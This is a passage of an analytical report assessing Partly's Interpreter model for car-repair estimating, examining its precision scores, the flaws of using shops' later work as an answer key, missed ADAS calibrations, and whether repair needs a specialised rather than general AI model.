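Repair procedures also change, so an estimator's knowledge of them may be out of date within months. The news list beside I-CAR's *How to Use the OEM Partial Part Replacement Search* (2019) shows that in June 2026 General Motors issued a statement on repairing trailer hitches, which it revised in September. In March 2026, I-CAR updated its articles on repairing bumper covers near driver-assistance sensors for Audi, Mazda and Tesla.

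Calibrations are especially easy to miss. Cameras and radar units often sit where cars get hit, and a repair that doesn't touch a sensor can still require a calibration. To find every required calibration, the estimator has to match each line of the estimate to the right OEM procedure, according to FenderBender's *ADAS Assist Launches Calibration Verification Platform Built by Collision Professionals*.

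Variation in wording adds to the difficulty. Partly counts more than 25 ways of writing up a sensor calibration. One estimator might write "aim front camera" and another "ADAS recal", so a search for either phrase would miss the other. CCC's *Crash Course 2026* (2026) groups calibrating, aiming a camera and reflashing (reloading a module's software) into one category in its statistics.

### How often shops add work later

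By the end of 2025, about 70% of claims in CCC's data included a supplement, and supplements made up between a fifth and a quarter of repair costs. The average repair cost $4,818 that year, so supplements came to roughly $1,000 to $1,200 per car. Krumlauf's *The Current State of Calibrations* puts the average supplement at about $250 in 2009 and more than $1,060 in 2024.

Calibrations are quickly becoming more common. CCC found them on 28.3% of repairable estimates in 2025, up from 21.8% a year earlier. CollisionWeek's *CCC Launches Calibration Guidelines to Bring Provider ADAS Recommendations into Estimates* (2026) reports that the share reached 29.9% in the first quarter of 2026, but that only 47% of calibrations were on the initial estimate. Collision Repair Mag's *ADAS Calibrations* gives a higher share for 2025, 34.7%, up from 12.1% in 2022, based on data from Mitchell, another supplier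 of estimating software.

Dan Risley of CCC said that roughly 30% of calibrations appeared on the first supplement and another 30% on the second or later (CollisionWeek, *CCC’s Dan Risley Examines Trends in Scanning, Calibration*, 2025). Some shops may deliberately wait until they have taken the car apart before listing calibrations, which could explain the first group. Risley argued that this policy cannot explain the second group, which appeared after the shop had already had a chance to revise the plan.

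### How far estimators disagree

According to Partly, even expert estimators rarely agree on what a repair plan is missing. It has not published how often they do.

Quotes for the same repair vary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that undercover shoppers got quotes from $800 to $1,950 for a new bumper cover, reflector and taillight on a 2020 Nissan Sentra. The NZ Herald took a dented Honda Civic to several garages and got quotes from $250 to more than $600. Every shop priced the same three parts for the Sentra, so those quotes mostly reflect what shops charge. With a dent, the shop also has to decide how to fix it, and Edmunds' *Confessions From the Auto Body Shop* attributes very large differences between quotes to such judgement calls.

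Estimators also disagree about which work is necessary. Checkbook's shoppers collected more than 100 estimates for simple repairs, and some estimates included replacing undamaged parts. One shop wanted to charge an hour's labour for a test drive after replacing a trunk lid.

Interpreter's 37% would be much easier to judge if it were known how often a second experienced estimator's suggestions matched the shop's later work. If 40% of that estimator's suggestions on the same 100 plans matched, Interpreter would be about as good as a colleague, but if 80% matched, it would be far behind. Partly compared Interpreter with expert reviewers in the vehicle test but has not reported a human score for repair plans.

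### Precision without recall

The 37% figure measures precision. Partly has not given the recall, which here would be the share of the shop's later additions that Interpreter suggested.

Suppose the shop added 300 items across the 100 jobs. If Interpreter made 200 suggestions, 74 would match, and its recall would be 25%. If it made 600 suggestions, 222 would match, and its recall would be 74%. Precision is 37% in both cases, but in the second the model would be far more useful for catching missing work.

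CCC (2026) reports 84% for its photo-based tool. That figure is closer to a measure of recall, but it is a share of the final bill and includes obvious damage, so it can't be compared with Interpreter's score.

Partly's claim about wrong suggestions limits how many suggestions Interpreter can have made in total. Partly does not name the rival model, but Argon is a natural choice because it had the highest precision of the general models. Below, A is the number of suggestions Argon made, and I is the number Interpreter made.

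1. Argon made 0.83 × A wrong suggestions, and Interpreter made 0.63 × I.
2. Interpreter made fewer than half as many wrong ones, so 0.63 × I < 0.415 × A. Dividing by 0.63 gives I < 0.66 × A.
3. Interpreter's matches were 0.37 × I, which must be less than 0.244 × A. Argon's were 0.17 × A.
4. Since 0.244 ÷ 0.17 is about 1.4, Interpreter found fewer than about 1.4 times as many matches as Argon.

There is no lower limit, so Interpreter may have found less of the missing work than Argon did. The table shows three possibilities, assuming Argon made 1,000 suggestions, of which 170 matched and 830 were wrong.

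| Interpreter's suggestions | Matches | Wrong suggestions | Matches compared with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 658 | 243 | 415 | 1.4 times as many |
| 459 | 170 | 289 | The same |
| 300 | 111 | 189 | About two-thirds as many |

In the last row, Interpreter is more cautious than Argon. Its suggestions are right more than twice as often, but it misses 59 items that Argon would have caught. An F1 score, like the one Spamers used in June, would show which row is most accurate.

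Partly may instead have meant the number of wrong suggestions for every correct one. That number was 1.7 for Interpreter and 4.9 for Argon, which also fits "fewer than half as many". On that reading, the claim follows from the precision scores and doesn't show how many suggestions either model made.

Interpreter's lead in precision is unlikely to be luck. Even if Interpreter made only one suggestion per job and Argon made about 152 in total, the fewest that step 2 allows, the 95% interval for the 20-point lead would be about 9 to 31 points, assuming the suggestions are independent. More suggestions would narrow the interval.

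### The shop's later work as an answer key

Using the shop's own additions as the answer key means the test measures how well a model predicts what the shop did, which may have been too little or too much. The advantage is that the additions come from real repairs and don't require a panel of experts, who would probably disagree with each other.

Calibrations that the shop should have done but didn't are probably the biggest problem. If a model suggests one of these, it is right about the car, but the suggestion is scored as wrong. This could happen often. FenderBender's *Revv Maturity Curve Shows Shops Are Missing ADAS Calibration Opportunities* reports that 65% of repairs now need at least one recalibration, according to Revv, which sells calibration software. That is about twice the share of estimates that list one. Revv benefits from a high figure, but Risley said that carmakers also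 think shops do too few calibrations.

The next table combines Revv's figure with CCC's for early 2026. It assumes that each car needs at most one calibration and that shops do only the calibrations they list.

| Calibration | Cars out of 100 |
|---|---|
| On the first estimate | 14 |
| Added later | 16 |
| Needed but never listed | 35 |
| Not needed | 35 |

A perfect model would suggest a calibration for the 51 cars that need one and don't have it on the first estimate. The shop would later add only 16 of those calibrations, so the model's precision would be 31%. A crude program that suggested a calibration for every car without one would match the shop's additions on 16 of 86 cars, or 19%, which is slightly better than Argon's score in Partly's test.

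These percentages show that a very good model and a very simple one can get similar scores against this answer key. They don't show that Interpreter beat a perfect model, because they cover only calibrations, while Partly's cover all kinds of work. A model could even score above 31% on calibrations by learning which required calibrations shops tend to skip and leaving those out. Interpreter's training on past repairs might encourage this, even though Partly excluded this shop's data from the training.

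Hidden damage causes a different problem. Suppose a bracket behind the bumper is bent, but neither the photos nor the first estimate shows it. Omitting the bracket doesn't lower a model's precision, but a recall score would count it as a miss, even though the model had no evidence of the damage. A model that suggests a bracket on every front-end job will sometimes get credit for a lucky guess. Partly could avoid both effects by excluding damage found during teardown from the scoring, if the shop's records identify it.

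Insurers also affect the answer key. Supplements on insurance claims generally need the insurer's approval, according to Krumlauf. A writer in BodyShop Business recalls an appraiser who would take a copy of the shop's estimate to his car and cut it to the minimum. If an insurer refuses to pay for a necessary operation, the shop may drop it, or do it for free and leave it off the bill. In either case, a model that suggested the operation loses a point.

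Conversely, if the shop in Partly's test had replaced undamaged parts, as some shops Checkbook visited proposed to do, a model would have gained points for suggesting the same parts.

Some of the 100 jobs may have had no later additions. If the jobs were typical, about 30 would have had none, and every suggestion on those would count as wrong, however sensible. A model that made the same number of suggestions on each job could then reach at most 70% precision. Partly has not said whether it picked only jobs with added work.

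Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a match. A calibration can be described in more than 25 ways, so a strict text comparison would reject many correct suggestions. It would probably lower the general models' scores most, because Interpreter may have learned the trade's shorthand from repair records. A loose comparison might accept "calibrate sensors" when the shop had calibrated one particular radar unit.

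Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking suggestions against what the carmaker requires. FenderBender's *Study* (2020) describes how the company adasThink checked 100 Canadian estimates this way. The repairs needed 122 calibrations, but the estimates listed only 15, a recall of 12%. Of the 15 estimates that included a calibration, nine also replaced the sensor, which makes the need for calibration very hard to overlook. The figures are old, but the same method would count Interpreter's suggestion of a necessary calibration as correct whether or not the shop did the calibration.

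### A needless suggestion and a missed calibration

A wrong suggestion usually wastes a little of the estimator's time. Interpreter's precision is 37%, so an estimator has to read an average of 2.7 of its suggestions to find one that matches. The average is 5.9 for Argon, 6.7 for GPT-6 Astra and 8.3 for Fable 5.2. If each suggestion takes a minute to check, Interpreter saves about three minutes per match compared with Argon.

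The cost is higher if the estimator accepts a suggestion for work the car doesn't need. Calibrations cost about $500 per car in CCC's data, and *Navigating Complexity in Collision Claims* (Mandell, 2026) gives an average of $688 for estimates that include them. The customer may also wait longer. According to Krumlauf, repairs with one calibration took about three days longer in 2024 than repairs with none, although the cars that had a calibration probably also had more damage.

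Missing a necessary calibration also delays the repair if the shop finds out later, because it then has to stop work, book the calibration and often wait for the insurer. Krumlauf found that repairs finished about half a day sooner when the calibration was on the first estimate. On repairs costing more than $10,000, the difference was over a day and a half. Appraisers complete more supplements on Fridays than on any other day, so a car may sit all weekend waiting for approval.

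If nobody notices, the consequences can be much worse. A camera aimed one degree to the side would misplace a car 50 metres ahead by about 0.9 metres, or roughly a quarter of a lane, unless the system corrected the error or switched itself off. Automatic braking and lane-keeping rely on such measurements. Mandell notes that even small changes in the body's dimensions can affect these sensors. A badly calibrated car could behave in unplanned ways and injure or kill someone, according to FenderBender's *The Ins, Outs, and Arounds of Calibration* (2020). These figures don't show how often missed calibrations lead to crashes, so the risk is hard to quantify.

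It makes sense to suggest a calibration even when it is probably unnecessary. If a wrong suggestion wastes one minute and a missed calibration wastes an hour, a suggestion is worth making when the chance that the car needs the calibration is above 1 in 61, or about 1.6%. Including the risk of crashes and injuries would lower that threshold.

For calibrations, recall matters more than precision. If Argon found more of the missing calibrations than Interpreter, it could be the better safety check despite being wrong far more often, and Partly's results do not rule this out. However, an estimator who has to dismiss five out of six suggestions may stop reading them carefully.

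A repair assistant could set different thresholds for different work, listing any calibration the car might need but suggesting a trim clip only when the repair probably needs one. A shop would need separate scores for calibrations and minor items to judge how well Interpreter does this, because the 37% figure counts a missing clip and a missing camera calibration equally.

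## Does vehicle repair need a specialised model?

Partly's tests are meant to support a broader argument, that vehicle repair needs an AI model of its own. Levi Fawcett, Partly's chief executive, made this argument in TechRadar in July 2026, and Partly's white paper had set out much of it nine months earlier. It has four premises:

1. Repair tolerates almost no error.
2. The data needed to avoid errors is not on the open web.
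3. That data is a web of relationships, which calls for a different kind of model.
4. Use in repair shops keeps improving the model.

If all four are true, a general model starts behind Partly's and falls further behind as shops use Interpreter. Fawcett concludes that general AI in its current form cannot solve the parts problem.

The white paper recommends general models for booking appointments, answering customers and writing vehicle listings, and according to Partly, Fawcett said in November that general AI can read an estimate. The disagreement is about work that depends on the exact car. Even if the first two premises are true, a shop might need only a general model, good data and a way to check the answers for that work.

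### How little error a shop can accept

A headlight that almost fits is useless, and small differences in accuracy per part compound over an order. Based on the November scores, Interpreter would get every part right in a ten-part order about six times as often as Gemini 4 Argon. According to the white paper, another reason to distrust general AI is that its design produces "probable matches, not exact ones".

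Interpreter is a language model, according to the model card Partly published in mid-2026. Like general models, it therefore writes by choosing words likely to come next, but either kind of model can give an exact part number by finding it in a catalogue and copying it.

Interpreter's first answer was also wrong for a quarter of the parts in November. If repair tolerates almost no error, neither Interpreter nor Argon should order parts unsupervised. A shop needs a way to catch their mistakes. Ordinary software with access to a catalogue can check whether a part number exists, is current and fits the VIN, whichever model suggested it.

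Partly could reply that such a check only finds the mistake, and somebody must still look up the right part. That is a good reason to prefer the more accurate model, but it would also favour a general model if one became more accurate.

General models still make serious mistakes when they give repair advice. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and lost data. Experienced technicians wrote the reference answers, and another language model scored the responses. GPT-5.4 did best, but every model made substantial errors. Some recommended trying to revive a device before its data was secured. The results support Fawcett's worry about errors, but the test included no cars and no specialised model, so it does not show that specialised training would prevent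 them.

### Whether a general model needs only the data

The second premise is the most convincing, because a model cannot work out which of the two RAV4s needs the plain bumper cover by reasoning from a VIN alone. Partly spent years arranging its agreements with more than 50 manufacturers.

This shows that repair needs data from outside the open web, but not that it needs a specialised model to use that data. Fawcett's own advice to investors is consistent with this. He tells them to ask how hard a company's dataset is to assemble, how deeply its model is built into daily work, and how well the model reasons within its field. A competitor with a general model could have the first two.

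Partly has not reported testing a general model that had access to Partly's catalogue, which would provide the most direct evidence. Products from other companies offer some indirect evidence.

OEC introduced its AI Repair Assistant on November 2, 2026, the day before Partly launched PartlyRepair AI. The assistant drafts repair plans from OEM procedures, according to CollisionWeek's *OEC Launches AI Repair Planning Tools and Unified Parts Search* (2026). An estimator can describe the damage in ordinary language, and each answer links to the procedure it came from. In early use, some research that had taken 30 to 45 minutes took two to five minutes, according to FenderBender.

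OEC's announcement does not name the model behind its assistant. It may be a general model connected to OEC's library of procedures, or one that OEC trained for the purpose. The diagnostic assistants that Bosch demonstrated in November 2025 and Meko announced in March 2026 could also use either kind, since S&P Global describes their repair records but not their models. All three companies use their records as a selling point, which weakly suggests that the records are harder to copy than the models.

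In at least one case, a general model repaired a car after somebody connected it to the right data. Muhammad Zulali, a developer, owned a 1994 Jeep Cherokee that kept failing California's emissions test. TechRadar's *Claude just reverse-engineered a 1994 Jeep Cherokee* reports that he used a $3 circuit board to connect Anthropic's Claude to the Jeep's computer. Claude worked out how to read live temperatures, voltages and fuel consumption, then copied the computer's program. The program contained a California-only setting that reduced the fuel supply in some conditions and could have raised the emissions. Zulali changed the setting with AI-written code, and the Jeep passed about a week after the work began. He said that Claude did most of the diagnosis and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, did most of the work on the computer's memory.

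One success by a skilled owner is weak evidence of how often this would work, and people are less likely to publicise failures. But the model needed a connection to information that was in the car and not on the web, rather than training on Jeeps. A general model that has only a VIN also lacks that kind of connection.

Partly's best reply is that connecting a general model to manufacturers' data is not enough, because the model might do badly with 50 catalogues in 50 formats. The white paper says Interpreter is not an "AI wrapper on existing catalogs". But Partly's standard catalogue solves much of the problem of differing formats, and a general model could use that database too.

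### Who can get carmakers' data

Some carmakers, including BMW and Tesla, already sell repair or vehicle data to outside companies. Laws requiring other carmakers to do the same would further weaken Partly's advantage.

The European Union has such a law, a 2018 regulation on vehicle approval that requires the machine-readable parts database described earlier and gives "independent operators" access to it. The term covers publishers of technical information as well as repair shops, so a software company may qualify. Manufacturers can charge a reasonable fee for access. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the truckmaker Scania, that the regulation requires manufacturers to supply VINs. Without them, a parts company can't reliably match a database entry to a particular vehicle.

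The closest American equivalent is the REPAIR Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025. It would require carmakers to give owners, and the independent shops they choose, access to repair information, tools and the data the car generates. Its supporters mainly want independent shops to compete with dealers. The final wording and the terms carmakers set would determine whether an AI company could use the same right to copy a manufacturer's whole catalogue, since letting a shop look up one car is very different from licensing millions of records.

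Wider access would also help Partly, which now pays for licences. The company would lose some of its protection from competitors but keep its standard catalogue, which the law doesn't require carmakers to produce. Partly or anyone else could test how much wider access matters by repeating the November tests on European cars and giving the general models the data that the regulation already makes available.

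### Whether the web of parts needs a different model

Fawcett describes parts data as a constantly changing graph, meaning a network of connected facts. A VIN leads to a trim, the trim to a version of a headlight, and the headlight's old part number to a new one. A shop must also consider the insurer's rules, the supplier's stock and the agreed prices. A part that meets nine conditions out of ten may still be unusable. Fawcett argues that repair therefore needs a model built to read structured catalogues and follow absolute rules, while general models are designed to be useful in conversation.

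He is right that a model should not estimate whether a part fits when a catalogue settles it. But databases have stored networks like this for decades, and ordinary software can reject any part that breaks a rule. That leaves the AI model to understand the request, look up the right facts and explain the result, all of which general models can do. Interpreter 3 seems to divide the work similarly, since Partly says it calls on specialised models and other tools. The premise is a good argument for building a whole system around repair, whether the model at its centre is general or specialised.

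Fawcett also says that a model for repair can't be made simply by fine-tuning a general one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from one field. Two research teams have tried this with vehicles, and both got large improvements.

#### Hitachi's diagnosis model

*Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Hitachi built to help diagnose faults in cars. Hitachi started with Llama 3.2, a general model from Meta with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). This is tiny compared with the leading models, but a company can run it on its own computers and keep its data private.

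The team collected text from about 700,000 web pages, discarded anything unrelated to cars, and had a larger general model correct and expand the rest. They trained Llama on the result, then on roughly 20,000 questions and answers about cars written by GPT-4o, mixed with 52,000 general ones. Finally, they used general examples to train it to prefer the better of two answers.

The test had 876 multiple-choice questions, based on practice material for American mechanics' certification exams. Guessing would score about 25%. Meta's version of the small model, trained to follow instructions, scored 36.5%. Hitachi's version scored 45.3%, which is 77 more correct answers. The team also tried leaving out parts of the training.

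| Training added to the same 3-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|
| General questions and answers only | 30.7% |
| Car text, then general questions and answers | 37.8% |
| Car and general questions and answers, without the car text | 38.2% |
| Car text, then car and general questions and answers | 44.4% |
| The same, plus training on preferred answers | 45.3% |

Training on the car text and training on the car questions each raised the score by about seven points, and doing both raised it by nearly 14. Most of the text came from the public web, so training a model on a specific field can help even without licensed data.

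However, Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, scored 46.9% with no extra training on cars. It answered only 14 more questions correctly than Hitachi's model, a difference that could easily be chance. On this test, specialising a small model raised its score to about that of a general model nearly three times its size. Both Llama models date from 2024, and the team did not test any of the leading general models, which are far larger.

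#### The warranty-claims model

In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) had about 2 million car warranty claims, which are closer to Partly's private data. Each claim records the customer's complaint, the cause the technician found and the repair. The researchers trained a model to write the repair from the complaint and the cause.

They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter general model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, by a method called low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, or matrices. The method leaves each original matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a correction to add to it:

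W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so the two contain far fewer numbers than W₀. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α scales the correction. Mo and colleagues used a rank of 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many.

In February 2026, Partly compared Interpreter 3 with five commercial models on 1,500 claims that had not been used to train Interpreter 3. An answer passed if a separate program measured its meaning as close enough to what the technician had written.

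| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2% |

The order of the commercial models is suspicious, because GPT-5.2 came last despite being by far the most capable of OpenAI's three. It may have written fuller answers that looked less like a technician's brief notes. The fine-tuned model was trained on 2 million examples of those notes, so some of its lead probably comes from having learned their style.

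The fine-tuned model had learned more than style, though. People scored a separate set of 200 answers for meaning and judged 81.5% of the fine-tuned model's to be right or nearly right, compared with 62.1% of the usable answers from Qwen, a general model of similar size. The researchers also looked at 2,953 claims for tyres with damaged sidewalls, which repairers normally replace. Technicians had repaired only four of those tyres. The fine-tuned model suggested a repair once, compared with 65 times for Qwen and 262 for the original DeepSeek model with detailed instructions.

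No parts catalogue contains this sort of trade practice, but a model could learn it from past repairs. The rule about sidewalls is public, though, and a stronger general model might have learned it or be able to find it. The people checking the answers did not score the commercial models, so the study doesn't show how much of the 11-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash came from real knowledge. All five commercial models are also older than those in Partly's test.

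Both studies support Fawcett's view that examples from the field are valuable, and the claims study shows what private records can add. But the studies also count against his remark about fine-tuning, because a general base model was enough to achieve the improvement. Partly's broader task may still need more, but neither study found a limit that only a new kind of model could overcome.

### What a model learns from repair shops

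Partly's advantage may also grow with use. When a shop accepts a suggestion, returns a part or finishes a job, the result can become training data, and general models have no comparable supply of it. Returned parts are particularly valuable because they can reveal mistakes in the catalogue that no outsider would know about. Partly said in June that Interpreter trains continuously on live data.

The advantage may not keep growing. Many of the easiest mistakes disappear first, leaving those involving rare cars and unusual parts, for which even a large number of repairs provides few examples. Many parts are also returned for reasons other than being the wrong part, so a return is not always evidence of a mistake.

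Partly isn't the only company with such data. OEC's systems handle more than $14 billion of parts purchases a year and automate hundreds of millions of purchasing decisions, according to FenderBender. OEC already uses those records to test buying rules before shops adopt them. If the advantage goes to the company that sees the most orders, OEC might have it in the United States, where Partly has only just launched its assistant. However, the two companies' records may differ in quality, and a purchase alone doesn't show whether the part fitted.

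Partly has not published results that directly show how use has affected Interpreter's performance, and its figures for faster orders and fewer mistakes have not changed since October 2025. Each year's contribution would be clearer if Partly ran the same test on several versions of Interpreter, first keeping the training data constant and then keeping the rest of the system constant.

### Medicine, where the lead has changed hands

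The white paper lists medicine, law and finance as other fields where general AI struggles because precision matters. Medicine is a useful comparison because researchers have tested specialised and general models there several times since 2023, and the results have varied.

The early advantage of specialised models did not last. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 was among the best models at answering medical exam questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), from Microsoft, reports that GPT-4 beat it by a large margin with better prompting and no extra medical training, using about a tenth as many model calls.

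Companies have since built clinical assistants that combine a model with a medical library, which makes them more like Interpreter. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better on a 1,000-question test drawn from medical exams and from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that testers mark against criteria written by doctors.

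The published version, in *Nature Medicine*, used the newer general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. These models outperformed the clinical tools in all three evaluations. In one, the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summaries above Google search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026).

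In the peer-review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2026), one reviewer complained that the first version had fundamental flaws in its design. The reviewer still thought that the basic finding, that general models score highly on standard tests, "may be directionally correct".

A larger comparison in June 2026 had the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They showed 149 practising doctors pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without saying which system had written each answer. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost.

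| System | Wins minus losses, for accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, source quality, completeness and how easily a doctor could verify the answer. Its biggest lead was in source quality, at 38.8 points.

The test suited OpenEvidence in some ways. The questions came from its users, the company sent out the survey, and about half of the doctors had accounts with it. OpenEvidence also led among doctors without accounts, but by less. On questions from HealthBench, its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. GPT-5.5 may have been rated lower because its answers were brief, since its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

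Vishwanath and colleagues tested the systems' knowledge and marked their answers against set criteria, while Feng and colleagues asked specialists which answer they preferred. A system could know less and still give a busy doctor a better answer, with better sources. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, and say that general models could serve the same purpose. They did not test how much of the lead came from OpenEvidence's model and how much from its library.

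A comparison of models alone suggests that medical training helps, but not always enough to beat a stronger general model. *Medmarks* (2026) covers 61 models, including Baichuan M3, a medical model with 235 billion parameters. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan M3 had a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 51.6% for Qwen3, a general model of the same size, and 63.9% for GPT-5.2. On questions whose answers software can check, Baichuan M3 and Qwen3 were almost level, at 59.8% and 60.3%. As with Hitachi's small model, specialised training helped, and so did starting with a better general model.

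Repair differs from medicine in ways that could help Partly. General models can learn much medical knowledge from published articles and textbooks, while a car's build sheet usually isn't public. A part number is also easier to check than medical advice, which makes a good reference database more useful. But the medical results give little support to the idea that a need for precision guarantees specialised models a lasting lead. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points out that independent evidence is also lacking on whether specialised or general models improve patients' health. In repair, the equivalent of better health would be fewer returned parts and shorter repairs, and Fawcett himself advises buyers to ask about these.

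### From 5% to 63%

In July, Fawcett wrote that the best general models reached about 5% precision on part-identification tests, compared with over 90% for a purpose-built model. In November, Argon found 63% of the parts and Interpreter found 75%. Taken at face value, these figures show Partly's lead shrinking from about 85 points to 12 in four months.

The earlier tests and the November test must have used different tasks, so their results don't show a trend. Interpreter's own figure fell from over 90% to 75%, and it is very unlikely that Partly's model got that much worse. In November, each model had to give the exact number for one part as its first answer, and the general models could search the web. Fawcett did not describe the earlier tests or name the general models. The earlier tests may have resembled the June test that Spamers describes, in which a model had to work out a complete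 parts list from photos and could fail by misjudging the damage, before part numbers mattered. The general models in November may also have been newer, but nobody can tell how much that affected the results.

Argon found about 162 of the 257 parts (63%) without a licensed catalogue, which is still hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what general models can do. If the information needed to choose the right part were never on the open web, Argon should have found very few. For most of the 257 parts, a general model could get what it needed from public sources and its own training.

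There may be a limit somewhere above 63% for parts that depend on a build sheet or a private catalogue. The vehicle test shows such a limit, as the best general model identified only 4 of 20 cars. Fawcett's "in its current form" fairly describes that task, but licensing the missing records could remove the limit without the need to train a new model.

Interpreter scored 37% on planning repairs and Argon scored 17%, the result that best fits the case for specialised training. The warranty study shows that a model can learn from past jobs what repairs technicians actually make. But a general model might close some of the gap if it could search those jobs for similar cases before answering.

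Progress in general models may also help Partly. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test of models on medical records, found that specialised medical models lagged in part because their developers had started from outdated general ones. If Interpreter is built on a general model, Partly can avoid this problem by repeating the specialised training on a newer one, and each advance by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could raise Interpreter's scores along with Argon's. If Partly trained Interpreter from scratch, it has to match those advances with its own research and a far smaller budget.
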